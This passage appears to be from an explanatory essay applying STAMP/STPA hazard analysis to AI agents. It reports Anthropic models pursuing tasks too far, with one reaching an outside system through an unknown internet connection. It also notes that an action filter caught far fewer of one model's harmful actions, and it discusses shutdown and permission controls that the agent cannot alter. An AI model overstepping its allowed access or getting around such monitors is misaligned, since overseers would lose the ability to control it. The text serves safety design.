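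Because nobody can list every command that an agent could type into a computer, the analyst can list effects, such as contacting an outside system, spending money, deleting records or changing permissions, and apply the four types of unsafe control action to each. This works best if the designers make the agent request each effect through a separate program that can refuse. Even then, the same action can be safe on one system and harmful on another. Anthropic tested a filter in its coding product that blocks dangerous actions one at a time. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but 7 per cent of the internal research model's, perhaps because the research model's actions looked like a normal exercise. The separate program must therefore have a list of the systems in scope. An agent could also cause harm through a series of permitted steps, which a list of single effects will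 not reveal.

Neither company knew about the open internet connection, so it would not have appeared on their diagrams. Agents may also have unplanned channels between them. In the system it reached, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. Analysts already had to look for informal channels among people, such as the mail pickup point in the Black Hawk case. With agents, they should test whether the diagram is accurate and assume that a channel exists until someone has shown that it is closed. Anthropic now recommends having the model look for ways out of the test environment, under close supervision, before the real test begins.

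The assumption that controllers pursue the goals they have been given is harder to drop. STAMP does not require perfect loyalty, since it covers managers who put cost before safety, and an STPA analyst can ask whether someone might cause a problem on purpose. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task. They caused harm by pursuing that task too far, so even an agent with the right goal needs limits on how it pursues that goal.

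If an agent might have goals other than the intended ones, the analyst cannot rely on what it reports about itself. Under STPA's worst-case rule, the analyst can assume the agent will take any action open to it, then ask what would still prevent the hazard. The safeguards must be outside the agent's control, such as network logs it cannot edit, permissions it cannot change, and a shutdown command that works without its cooperation. People must also be willing to use that command, and they may not be if a hospital or a power grid depends on the agent.

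These measures work only while the agent cannot get around them. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework would apply to AI far more capable than people. They suggest that drawing the control structure could still be useful, because designers who find no effective way to control a system would learn that they should not build it.
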